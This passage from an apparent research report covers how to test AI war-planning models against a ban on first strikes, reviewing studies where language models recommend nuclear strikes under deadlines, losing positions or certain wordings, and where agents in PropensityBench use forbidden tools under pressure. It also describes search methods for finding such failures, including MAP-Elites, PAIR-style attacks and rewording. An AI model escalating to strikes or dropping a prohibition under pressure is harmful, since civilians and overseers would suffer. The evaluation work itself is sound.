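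Drinkall stresses that these measures concern conduct during a war, not the decision to start one. They exclude strikes on military targets, so a model could start a war by bombing an airbase without affecting any of them. Classifying strikes is also simpler for these measures than it would be for a first-strike ban. A hospital on the list counts as a civilian target regardless of what happened the turn before, but whether bombing an airbase is a first strike or a counterattack depends on earlier events in the simulation.

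A ban supplies a right answer, which the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark lacks. To apply the ban consistently, reviewers need written criteria and a form for recording what force the planner recommends, against whom, with which weapon, on what condition, and whether the target has attacked. A program can then use these facts to work out the verdict under each version of the ban, so reviewers don't have to reread all the answers if the developer later adopts a different rule.

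Reviewers should also score threatening, preparing and striking separately, because the single near-miss scale described earlier can mix angry language with real steps towards war. Each gets a 0 if it is absent, a 1 if the planner lists it as an option or attaches a condition to it, and a 2 if the planner recommends it outright. In the example below, nobody has attacked yet.

| Recommendation | Threatening | Preparing | Striking |
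|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the rival that a launch will mean war | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Move bombers forward in secret | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Move bombers forward in secret, and strike if the rival mobilises | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| "Retaliate" against the missile sites | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Under the absolute ban, a score of 2 for striking counts as a break. A score of 1 needs a second review to determine whether the planner only lists a strike or recommends one under some condition. The search can use all three scores to choose which crises to vary next, but adding them together would rank a loud threat with open preparations above a quiet attack.

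Several reviewers should score the same answers independently, and the developer should measure how well they agree. Simple percentages look too good when breaks are rare. Suppose two reviewers read 200 answers and each finds 18 breaks, but only 12 of these are the same. They give the same verdict on 94 per cent of the answers, yet chance alone would produce about 84 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

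κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score here is 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two reviewers agreed on only 12 of the 24 answers that at least one of them called a break. The developer should use the other 12 to find the unclear criteria and rewrite those criteria before the search begins.

A language model can do most of the reading in a large search, but even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If the planner breaks the ban in 10 crises out of 10,000, and the model catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will flag about 110 answers, only 10 of them real breaks. People can read all 110, and they should also read a random sample of the answers the model did not flag, because it may have misclassified a first strike as retaliation.

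## Whether timelines, rival power, alliances and wording change what models recommend

A search for violations of the ban varies the features of a crisis on the assumption that they change what the planner recommends. If the planner gives the same answer whatever the deadline, testing fifty deadlines wastes runs. If the wording of the briefing affects the answer more than the military balance does, a search that varies only the balance will miss most of the violations.

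Most of the evidence comes from three studies published in 2026: Payne's simulations of nuclear crises, the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, and Rian Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, which compares the same decision in four languages. Judging by their published prompts, none banned the models from striking first. The studies therefore measure how readily a model escalates when nothing forbids it, and a model that escalates readily might still obey a ban.

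Two studies from 2024 suggested that the scenario matters. Rivera and colleagues saw sudden escalation with no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine*, gave language models and national-security experts the same US-China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers. The 2026 studies use newer models and show more clearly which changes matter.

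### Deadlines

The most striking result on deadlines comes from Payne, who had three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 actions, which ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not their assigned numbers, which included 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, 850 for a threat against major cities and 1000 for all-out nuclear war.

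Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 reached step 450 or higher in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Its median highest step rose from 175 to 900. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won three-quarters of its deadline games.

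A change from one in six to eight in eight would happen by luck less than 1 per cent of the time. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them, which is a more serious problem than luck.

| Scenario | Deadline | What the briefing puts at stake | GPT-5.2's highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | none | the trust of allies | 125–250 |
| Power transition | none | standing as a leading power | 175–450 |
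| Resource race | 15 turns | rare minerals, winner takes all | 450–725 |
| Standoff | 12 turns | a territory vital to security | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | the government and its leaders' lives | 725–1000 |
| First-strike fear | 15 turns | total annihilation | 950–1000 |

Most of the briefings with deadlines also described graver dangers. In the first-strike briefing, failing to act preemptively meant certain destruction. In the standoff, one side was weaker in conventional forces and had to rely on nuclear deterrence. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, but he thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline affected their choices.

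The resource race is the best support for his reading, because nobody's survival was at stake and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games. In one of them it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", and won with a limited nuclear strike. But the rules encouraged this by penalizing a narrow defeat as heavily as a crushing one and ending the game before the rival could respond. Real mining permits also expire, but a real rival would still have missiles to retaliate with after the deadline.

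Payne also mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which the game did not enforce the deadline. GPT-5.2 de-escalated in those rounds, even though survival required striking first according to the briefing. This is close to the comparison a developer would want, with the same scenario and only the deadline changed. However, this scenario is not on the paper's list of open-ended games, so it is hard to know how far to rely on the remark.

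GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war (1000 on the escalation ladder) in two games, both times by accident. Any nuclear action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the ladder. GPT-5.2 had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes (725) in one game and a final nuclear warning (950) in the other. All-out war appears as GPT-5.2's choice in some of the paper's footnotes, but the main text corrects this. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, once, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game. In a search for breaks of the ban, the judge should therefore score the action the planner recommended and ignore any accidental escalation the simulator added.

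The count of eight in eight may also overstate how often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons. A threat against cities ranks higher on the ladder than a limited nuclear strike, so a model that only made threats could still pass 450. The ladder also records how far each side escalated, not whether it attacked first. A tactical strike in the middle of a war may be nuclear first use without being a first strike.

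The other two models acted much the same in games with a deadline as in those without one. The average step of GPT-5.2's actions rose from 78 to 200 with a deadline, while Claude's went from 187 to 198 and Gemini's from 183 to 180. Varying the deadline might therefore expose one planner's willingness to escalate but reveal nothing about another's. Payne concludes from GPT-5.2's results that a model that looks safe without time pressure should also be tested under it, and that advice holds even if the deadline caused only part of the change.

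### A growing rival, and a losing position

Fearon and Powell would expect a planner to have the strongest incentive to strike first when its side is declining. Payne wrote two scenarios about such a decline, with a different state rising in each. He reports that in every game using these scenarios, models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. Claude, playing a declining state, wrote of "limited time before my position deteriorates further".

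This is weak evidence that a rival's growth changes what a model recommends. The briefings told each model whether it was rising or declining and what it would lose by backing down. In its game against itself, Claude twice cited a line in its instructions saying that the opportunity might not come again, but a model that cites such a line might have attacked without it. No version of the scenario kept the balance of power steady for comparison, and the game had no rule that made the rising state's forces grow.

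GPT-5.2's results fit the theory rather badly. In Powell's model, a deadline and a growing rival matter for the same reason, a shift in power, so a planner that reasons this way should react to both. GPT-5.2 escalated no higher than 450 in the power-transition games, and it lost them. It may have responded more to the certainty of losing at a fixed moment than to a gradual decline, but the scenarios differ in too many other ways to be sure.

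*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* varies the planner's current position more directly. Nine models each advised Alpha, the only state with nuclear weapons, in the last round of its contest with Beta over an invented resource. Alpha was either losing badly (with 10 per cent of the resource to Beta's 55), level (30 each) or winning easily (55 to 10). Touchent ran each combination of model, position and language 30 times. The table gives the percentage of English runs in which the model launched.

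| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 88 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Opus launched only when that was the only way to avoid defeat. A developer who tested it only in balanced crises would have seen no launches in 30 runs and might have called it safe. Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often when they were winning, though both still launched in many runs where all they could gain was certainty of winning, and three other models launched in every run.

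Beta's earlier conduct varies along with the score, because Touchent wrote a different nine-round history for each position. In all three versions, Beta was already fighting at full scale by the last round, so a launch would be the first use of nuclear weapons but not a first strike. A summit was also about to freeze the situation for good, so the test shows how models act when they are losing now rather than when they fear losing later.

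A developer could easily test the effect of rival growth directly by keeping today's forces the same, with the planner's side having a 70 per cent chance of winning a war now, and varying only the forecast of that chance for next year. A planner that follows Powell's logic, with the 25-point threshold from the earlier example, would wait if the forecast were 60 per cent and strike if it were 40. No published study appears to have run this test on a language model, with or without a ban on striking first.

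### Promises to allies

In Payne's alliance scenario, three allies are watching the dispute and will reconsider their commitments if the model's state looks weak. Four more states are deciding whom to align with. The results depended heavily on which models were playing. Claude and Gemini reached the threat of strategic nuclear war, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond signalling. The game between GPT-5.2 and Claude fell in between, peaking at 575. On the thirteenth turn, Claude made a limited nuclear strike while GPT-5.2 was still only signalling.

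A model can therefore use nuclear weapons in a crisis that involves an alliance, but these games can't show that the alliance caused it, because every game in this scenario included the same watching allies. The briefing also concerns reputation, and none of the allies is under attack. The scenario therefore leaves out the case that seems most likely to strain a ban, in which waiting means letting an ally be defeated.

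The simulated Greenland dispute measured the effect of text that primed the models for coercion. It didn't test the effect of alliances, which would require changing what one state had promised another.

Jensen and colleagues left present-day alliances out of their scenarios so that they could put different states into the same crisis. Models may still consider alliances that the prompt doesn't mention. One benchmark question was whether Japan should build nuclear weapons, with no mention of allies. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, recommended against it, partly because the American nuclear umbrella already protected Japan. A developer who wants a crisis without allies may therefore need to use invented countries or state in the briefing that no treaty applies.

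A controlled test would need at least three versions of one crisis, with the same military facts and time available. The rival would threaten a treaty ally in one version, a friendly state without a treaty in another, and only the planner's own country in the third. No such test seems to have been published, although in the toy planner the loss from failing an ally (a) can lead the planner to break the ban, just as the military balance can.

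### Added sentences, and the state being advised

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark includes the largest controlled test of wording. In each of its 76 escalation scenarios, eight models chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues posed every question in three versions. One had no added text. The other two added a sentence calling the situation a threat to the state's survival and another raising a nuclear strike as a possible response, strategic in one version and tactical in the other.

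Under the strategic version, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, from 15.8 to 24.0 per cent. It rose by 4.2 points for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The effect on the other five models was too small to distinguish from chance. The tactical version clearly changed only DeepSeek's share, by 5.4 points.

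The survival sentence never appeared alone, so it is unclear whether the models reacted to the danger or to the suggestion of a strike. Some versions of the sentence also add information, saying that analysts have judged the rival's actions a critical threat to national survival. A planner could reasonably treat that judgment as new evidence, so a change in its advice would not show that wording alone swayed it.

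Small average effects can hide large changes in individual scenarios, and a search is meant to find the worst cases. A rise of 4 points could mean that every scenario became slightly more dangerous, or that three of the 76 went from never producing a nuclear answer to always producing one while the other 73 stayed the same. The second possibility would matter far more to someone testing a ban, and a developer could check for it by comparing the versions scenario by scenario.

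The state being advised affected the results more than the added sentences did. Averaged over the eight models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 9.6 per cent when the models advised the United States, 12.3 for China, 16.8 for France, 19.9 for Pakistan and 31.1 for North Korea. GLM's share rose from 12.6 per cent for the United States to 55.0 for North Korea. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead had its highest share for Pakistan, at 16.2 per cent, compared with 13.8 for North Korea.

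Some of these differences between countries may be sensible. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a good adviser might weigh that option differently for Pakistan than for India. Jensen and colleagues therefore avoid calling the differences bias. But they are a problem for tests that use invented countries, because a planner may treat "State Alpha" differently from the country it will serve. A planner for American headquarters will nearly always advise the United States, so its developer should keep the United States as the advised country in tests and vary the adversary.

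These rates also don't measure how often the models recommended striking first. The models very rarely chose to use nuclear weapons, so nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Conventional force was far more common, at 15 to 26 per cent depending on the model, and an absolute ban covers conventional first strikes too. But in some scenarios the adversary has already attacked. One begins after conventional strikes have destroyed half of the state's nuclear arsenal, so a conventional response would be retaliation. Jensen and colleagues have published the scenarios and the answers, so a developer could pick out the scenarios in which nobody has attacked yet and count the attacks recommended in them.

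### Language

Translation can change the wording of a crisis without changing its facts, so it tests the effect of wording more cleanly than an analyst's warning does. Touchent posed his last-round decision in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a launch for the cases where language made the most difference.

| Model and position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
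|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90 | 43 | 57 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93 | 17 | 90 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, winning | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |

The three Claude models were much more restrained in Japanese than in English. In the level and winning positions combined, they launched in 5 of 180 Japanese runs, compared with 52 of 180 English ones. The paper concentrates on this drop, but the increases in other languages are more useful for finding violations of the ban. Opus launched from a level position in 9 of 30 Portuguese runs but never in English, so an English-only test would have missed this. When winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in about half of its English runs and all of its French ones.

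To find the source of the effect, Touchent gave Sonnet the winning position again and told it which language to reason in. Reasoning in Japanese instead of English cut the launch rate from 93 to 37 per cent with an English prompt and from 80 to 7 per cent with a Japanese one. Changing the language of the prompt while Sonnet reasoned in English had a much smaller effect, which could have been chance. Claude Opus had translated the prompts, and a slanted translation might have caused part of the original difference, but it can't explain the fall from 93 to 37 per cent, because both groups received the same English scenario.

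Without any instruction about reasoning, Sonnet launched from the same position in 40 per cent of English runs. Surprisingly, telling it to think through and write out all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent. Military staff would probably regard such an instruction as harmless, or even good practice, since it gives them reasons to check. Few developers would think to list it among dangerous scenario parameters.

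Touchent suggests that reasoning in Japanese brings in moral language that is missing from the prompt. In 13 of its 30 English answers from the winning position, Sonnet used words about morality, civilians or excessive force, and it launched in one of those 13. It launched in 11 of the other 17. Touchent compiled the list of words after reading the answers, and a model writes its reasons and its decision together, so the moral language may not be what prevented the launches.

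Language made little difference for five of the nine models, four of which launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every language. Touchent concludes that language mostly affects decisions the model is already unsure about. The benchmark results partly fit this, because the added sentences changed DeepSeek's answers most, and its answers also varied most between identical runs. But when winning, Gemini 3 Flash launched in 79 per cent of English runs and 85 per cent of Japanese ones, so an unsure model isn't always sensitive to language.

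### GPT-5.2 in three different tests

All three studies tested GPT-5.2, so comparing its results shows how much the set-up matters. In the benchmark, it chose nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 escalation answers. In Payne's games, it crossed the 450 threshold once in six appearances without a deadline and every time with one. In Touchent's last round, it launched in all 90 English runs, including the 30 in which it had already won.

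No wording change in any of the studies moved GPT-5.2 that far. The benchmark asked for advice to a real state and set no rule for winning. Payne made the model a national leader whose rival could hit back. Touchent told the model that its leadership expected a win and that Beta could not retaliate. Such choices about the game can matter more than the features of the crisis, as the critics of simulated crises would expect.

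The comparison also casts doubt on Payne's suggestion that safety training leaves GPT-5.2 with some reluctance to destroy the other side completely. He noticed that the model never chose all-out war, even when it faced defeat, and that it described its nuclear strikes as limited to military targets. He suggests that the training sets a high threshold, which a deadline can push the model over without removing this reluctance, but adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. In Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 destroyed the other side nearly every time. Perhaps it treated the launch as a move in a board game, but then its reluctance depends on how seriously it takes the scenario, so a developer can't rely on it.

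### What an explicit ban might change

None of the published prompts contains anything like a ban on striking first. Jensen and colleagues told each model to act as an adviser on nuclear decisions and choose one option. Touchent left civilians and ethics out of the prompt. Two of Payne's briefings pushed toward striking. The first-strike briefing called for "decisive nuclear action", and the regime-survival briefing said that all options had to be considered.

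Adding a ban could change which parameters matter as well as how often a model recommends attacking. Suppose the chance of a later war (q) is 0.6 in the toy planner. Without a ban, the planner strikes whether its chance of winning that later war (p₁) is 0.4 or zero, so a developer who varied the rival's growth would see no effect and might drop that parameter from the search. With a ban of k = 0.3, rival growth determines whether the ban holds, because the planner waits when p₁ is 0.2 or more and strikes when it is 0.1 or less.

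Tests without a ban may also hide the effect of language on models that launched in nearly every run. GPT-5.2 already launched in 100 per cent of English runs, so another language could not raise its rate, and a preference that strong could also hide an effect in the other direction. If a ban brought the rate down to 10 per cent, the language of the briefing might start to matter. For Opus, language might stop mattering, because a ban could eliminate its launches in every language. It would therefore be a mistake to choose a search's parameters only from tests without a ban.

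A ban also changes which alternatives the planner recommends. Payne's ladder included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices. If war planners are similar, one barred from striking first will probably recommend threats or mobilisation before it recommends concessions. Some of those threats or mobilisations could make war more likely without breaking the ban.

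*PropensityBench* (2025), a test of AI agents outside the military, is closer to a test of an explicit prohibition. The agents had access to tools they were told to avoid, and under pressure they could use them anyway. This makes it plausible that an instruction not to strike first would also weaken under pressure. It is weak evidence of how often that would happen, because using forbidden software is very different from recommending an attack, and the agents' routine tasks involved no allies or rivals. Jia and colleagues' tests of office agents also suggest that prohibitions can weaken, since a warning about forbidden actions helped relatively little when the context was misleading.

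To measure the effect of a ban properly, a developer would run four versions of one crisis, with and without a deadline and with and without the ban, keeping everything else the same. The same design could test rival growth, alliances or language in place of the deadline. It would need more runs than most of these studies used. If the planner broke the ban in 1 per cent of runs without a deadline and 5 per cent with one, the developer would need roughly 300 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With only 30 runs of each, the developer would probably see no breaks without a deadline, and would have about a one in five chance of seeing none with one.

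## How much of the space of crises a search can cover

A developer can run four versions of one crisis 300 times each, but can't do the same for every crisis worth testing. Six parameters (the deadline, the rival's growth, the reliability of the intelligence, the threat to an ally, the cost of war and the planner's current position) with five settings each give 5⁶ = 15,625 crises. Running each one 300 times would require about 4.7 million answers from the planner, whereas Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 from eight models combined. This count also assumes only one wording per crisis. Writing each crisis in four languages, with 25 phrasings per language, would produce about 1.6 million briefings.

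Any practical search leaves most crises untested. Its value depends on which crises the developer tests and what the results imply about the rest.

### Testing every pair of settings

Software engineers face the same problem when they test a program with many options. They usually use a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of settings of any t options appears at least once. The number t is the array's strength, so an array of strength 2 includes every pair of settings. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives the example of a system with four options that have three values each. The system has 81 possible configurations, but ten tests include every pair of values.

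For the six crisis parameters, 25 tests are enough to cover every pair of settings of any two parameters. No shorter list could do this, because any two parameters have 25 pairs of settings. Each parameter's settings are numbered from 0 to 4, and the list has one test for each of the 25 combinations of two such numbers, x and y. In each test, the six parameters take the settings x, y, x + y, x + 2y, x + 3y and x + 4y, with each sum replaced by its remainder after dividing by 5. Any two of these values determine x and y, so every pair of settings appears exactly once. Latin hypercube sampling does not guarantee that every pair appears.

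But three parameters have 125 combinations of settings, and the 25 tests include only 25 of them, so they can miss a break. Suppose the toy planner's ban is fixed at k = 0.3 and three parameters each take five evenly spaced values: the chance of later war (q) from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of winning it (p₁) from 0.1 to 0.5, and the loss from failing an ally (a) from 0 to 0.2. The other three parameters have no effect. The planner then strikes only when q is 0.5, p₁ is 0.1 and a is at least 0.15. Exactly one test in the array has that q and p₁, and only two of the five values a could take in that test lead to a strike. If the developer numbers the settings at random, the array therefore misses the break 60 per cent of the time.

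An array of strength 3 would always catch this break, and it takes 125 tests. Each further step in strength multiplies the number of tests by five, up to all 15,625 at strength 6. Developers who stop at a lower strength assume that most failures involve only a few parameters at once, as *TestifAI* (2026) states in discussing neural network testing. This assumption has some support in conventional software. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) reports that empirical studies suggest arrays of strength 4 to 6 sometimes come close to testing everything.

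No one seems to have checked the assumption for war planners, and it is open to doubt because a planner may weigh many pressures together and recommend a strike only when their sum is large enough. In the extreme case, it recommends one only when all six parameters are at their worst settings, and an array of 25 tests has a 1 in 625 chance of including that crisis. A neighbourhood search guided by a good near-miss score could reach it in 24 single steps, even starting with all six parameters at their mildest settings. The tests in the array are therefore sensible starting points for the search.

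The guarantee also depends on how the developer divides a crisis into parameters, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains for models that answer questions about images. Suppose a crisis can involve any of five allies, five levels of threat and five deadlines. A developer who treats ally and threat as one parameter with 25 settings needs at least 125 tests to cover every pair of settings, and those tests include every combination of ally, threat and deadline. A developer who treats ally and threat as two parameters could also truthfully report testing every pair after only 25 tests, which leave out four-fifths of those combinations.

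Some combinations are also impossible, since a rival can't be ten minutes from launching missiles it won't own until next year. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) has a small example in which excluding impossible combinations leaves 34 of 36. The developer should specify the impossible combinations before building the array, because each crisis in the 25-test array contains 15 pairs of settings that appear in no other crisis. Deleting a crisis because one of those pairs is impossible would leave the other 14 untested.

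### The worst crisis found in each region

A covering array needs parameters that a program can set directly. When an attacker model writes the crises, some features can be measured only afterwards, such as how desperate the briefing sounds or whether the planner cites the deadline, an ally or revenge to justify a strike. Quality-diversity search can handle these features. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes its best-known version, MAP-Elites.

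The developer picks a few features and divides each into bands to make a grid of cells. The program writes some random crises, runs the planner on them and puts each in the cell that matches its features. It then picks an occupied cell at random, changes a copy of the crisis stored there and tests the new version. The new version goes into the cell that matches its own features if that cell is empty, or if the new version brings the planner closer to recommending a strike than the crisis already there. After thousands of rounds, the grid holds the worst crisis found for each cell. Mouret and Clune note that developers who can set the features directly don't need the algorithm, because they can go through the cells one by one.

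A cell may stay empty because no crisis has that combination of features, or because the search failed to write one. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), for example, used MAP-Elites to look for harmful answers from language models, sorting prompts by how indirect their requests were and how much authority they claimed. Each search had 15,000 queries to fill a grid of 625 cells. The searches filled 63 per cent of the cells for Llama-3-8B, 72 per cent for GPT-5-Mini and only 36 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B.

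Most of the grid was within reach for GPT-OSS-20B, although MAP-Elites filled only 227 cells. PAIR, an attack method in which a language model keeps refining its prompts, filled 63 per cent of the same grid for that model with the same budget. The two features also describe the prompt, not the answer, so a prompt that fills a cell for one model should fill it for another. The GPT-5-Mini search showed that at least 452 cells could be filled, so MAP-Elites must have missed at least 225 that it could have filled for GPT-OSS-20B, assuming that the model scoring the prompts was consistent. Running a second search method on a war planner is an easy way to find out how many empty cells come from the weakness of the first.

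A filled cell can also mislead, because it contains the worst crisis the search found there, and a worse one may remain. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) therefore count the cells a search has visited separately from those in which it found a failure, and count neither as safe without further evidence. They studied models that grade the steps of another model's reasoning, using a grid of 25 cells defined by the type and size of an edit to that reasoning. They warn that two edits in the same cell can differ greatly in meaning and that new types of edit may lie outside the grid.

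Covering nearly all of a grid does not guarantee that a search has found the worst failures. Shihab and Afrin built an artificial grid of 576 cells in which they knew the severity of the worst failure in each cell, on a scale from 0 to 1. They assumed perfect repair of every cell the search had reached. With 96 per cent of the cells covered, the worst remaining failure still scored 0.62. Raising coverage from 55 to 82 per cent had not reduced the worst remaining score, because the worst cell was still among those left.

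A developer can limit the worst case only by knowing how quickly the danger changes between one crisis and the next. In Shihab and Afrin's result, the worst failure is at most

ε + L × r

where ε is the worst result among the tested cases, r is the greatest distance from any possible case to the nearest tested one, and L is the most the severity can change per unit of distance. Suppose a planner's strike rate could change by at most 1 percentage point for each day added to or taken from the deadline. If tests at every fourth day all gave rates of 1 per cent or less, no deadline in between could give more than 3 per cent.

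A planner that behaves like Schelling's calculating player switches from waiting to attacking at a threshold, so nobody can assume that it will give similar advice in similar crises. Small changes in wording can also sharply change a model's answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the models under test. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent under the worst rewording. If war planners are as sensitive to wording, testing one version of a briefing gives little assurance about a close paraphrase.

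### Finding a break and estimating how often breaks occur

A search concentrates on crises where a break looks likely, so 40 breaks in 10,000 searched crises don't imply that the planner would break the ban in 0.4 per cent of crises in service. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can overstate the risk by finding failures too rare ever to come up in use, or understate it by missing others because it looks in the wrong place or settles on a good attack when a better one exists.

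To estimate how often the planner breaks the ban, the developer has to draw crises at random from a stated distribution. Suppose 10,000 independent draws, with one run each, produce no break. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.0003. The developer can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.03 per cent. When no breaks occur, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of draws.

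Of the 15,625 crises, 0.03 per cent is between four and five, so the result is compatible with four crises in which the planner recommends a first strike every time. The bound also depends on the judge recognising every break. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to 0.06 per cent.

More fundamentally, the bound applies only to the distribution the developer drew from. Giving all 15,625 crises the same chance is convenient, but real crises are not equally likely, and a hostile state may deliberately create one of the four. The bound also doesn't apply to 10,000 scenarios from an attacker model, because the attacker chooses each one in light of earlier answers, so they are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. Ten thousand failed attacks by a capable attacker may be better evidence that the ban holds than 10,000 random draws, but the developer can't calculate a percentage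 from them.

### How many runs one crisis needs

The planner's answers to the same crisis vary, so a dangerous crisis can look safe in a small test. In the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, identical runs often produced different answers. The table assumes that each run of a given crisis has the same probability of leading to a recommended strike, independent of the other runs.

| Share of runs that recommend a strike | Chance that five runs show at least one | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
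|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 2% | 10% | 149 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

Testing all 15,625 crises 149 times each would take 2.3 million runs, so the developer has to choose between testing more crises and running each one more times. Suppose one crisis in a hundred leads to a strike in 2 per cent of runs and the others never do. With 10,000 runs, testing 10,000 random crises once each has an 86 per cent chance of showing at least one break. Testing 67 crises 149 times each has only a 47 per cent chance, because the sample may not include a dangerous crisis. Spreading the runs over many crises is therefore better for discovering that a problem exists, but the developer needs repeated runs before calling a particular crisis safe. A sensible compromise is to run many crises a few times and save longer series of runs for those with high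 near-miss scores.

Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained models to measure how many more of the questions get a harmful answer when each is repeated. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the questions when it answered each once with its most likely words. When it answered each question 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3 to 18 per cent.

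They also found that importance sampling can measure such small probabilities from fewer answers. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If an altered planner wrote a certain recommendation to strike 2,000 times as often as the real one, each occurrence would count as 1/2,000 of a break. The method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It needs access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training), which the company that built a planner would have but an outside tester might not.

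Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, took the idea further by changing the model's weights, and tested it on events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95 per cent of the estimates on GPT-2 were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. That is impressive for events this rare, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a program can check exactly whether these events occurred. A judge deciding whether a long plan contains a first strike will make mistakes far more often than once in 10 million answers.

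### Forecasting the worst crisis from a small sample

Jones and colleagues use a small sample of inputs to estimate how likely the unwanted behaviour is on the worst input in a larger set. They measure the probability p of the behaviour for each input in the sample and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each score is, fit a straight line, and extend it to larger numbers of inputs.

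Suppose, as a simplified example, that a developer tests a planner on 1,000 random crises and finds that one in 100 has a strike probability of at least 0.1 per cent, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 per cent. The line through these two points predicts that the worst of 10,000 crises will have a strike probability of about 5 per cent, and the worst of 100,000 about 13 per cent. This would warn the developer of serious breaks of the ban even if none had occurred in testing.

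Jones and colleagues used samples of 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst risk among 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a war planner, since a forecast of 1 per cent could mean a true risk anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. They also forecast how often a model would pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question, which is closer to choosing from a menu of military options. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 in the cases that matter most, where no input in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than the good one.

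These forecasts assume that the sample and the later inputs come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the method can fail even without an attacker. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050 was about sixty times too low.

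This can happen, they explain, when the sample lacks a rare kind of input that behaves differently from the rest. If a planner breaks the ban mainly when an ally secretly asks it to, and no sampled crisis includes such a request, the line describes only the other crises. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line, which sharply reduced the forecast error in their experiments. It isn't known whether this would work for anything as complicated as military advice.

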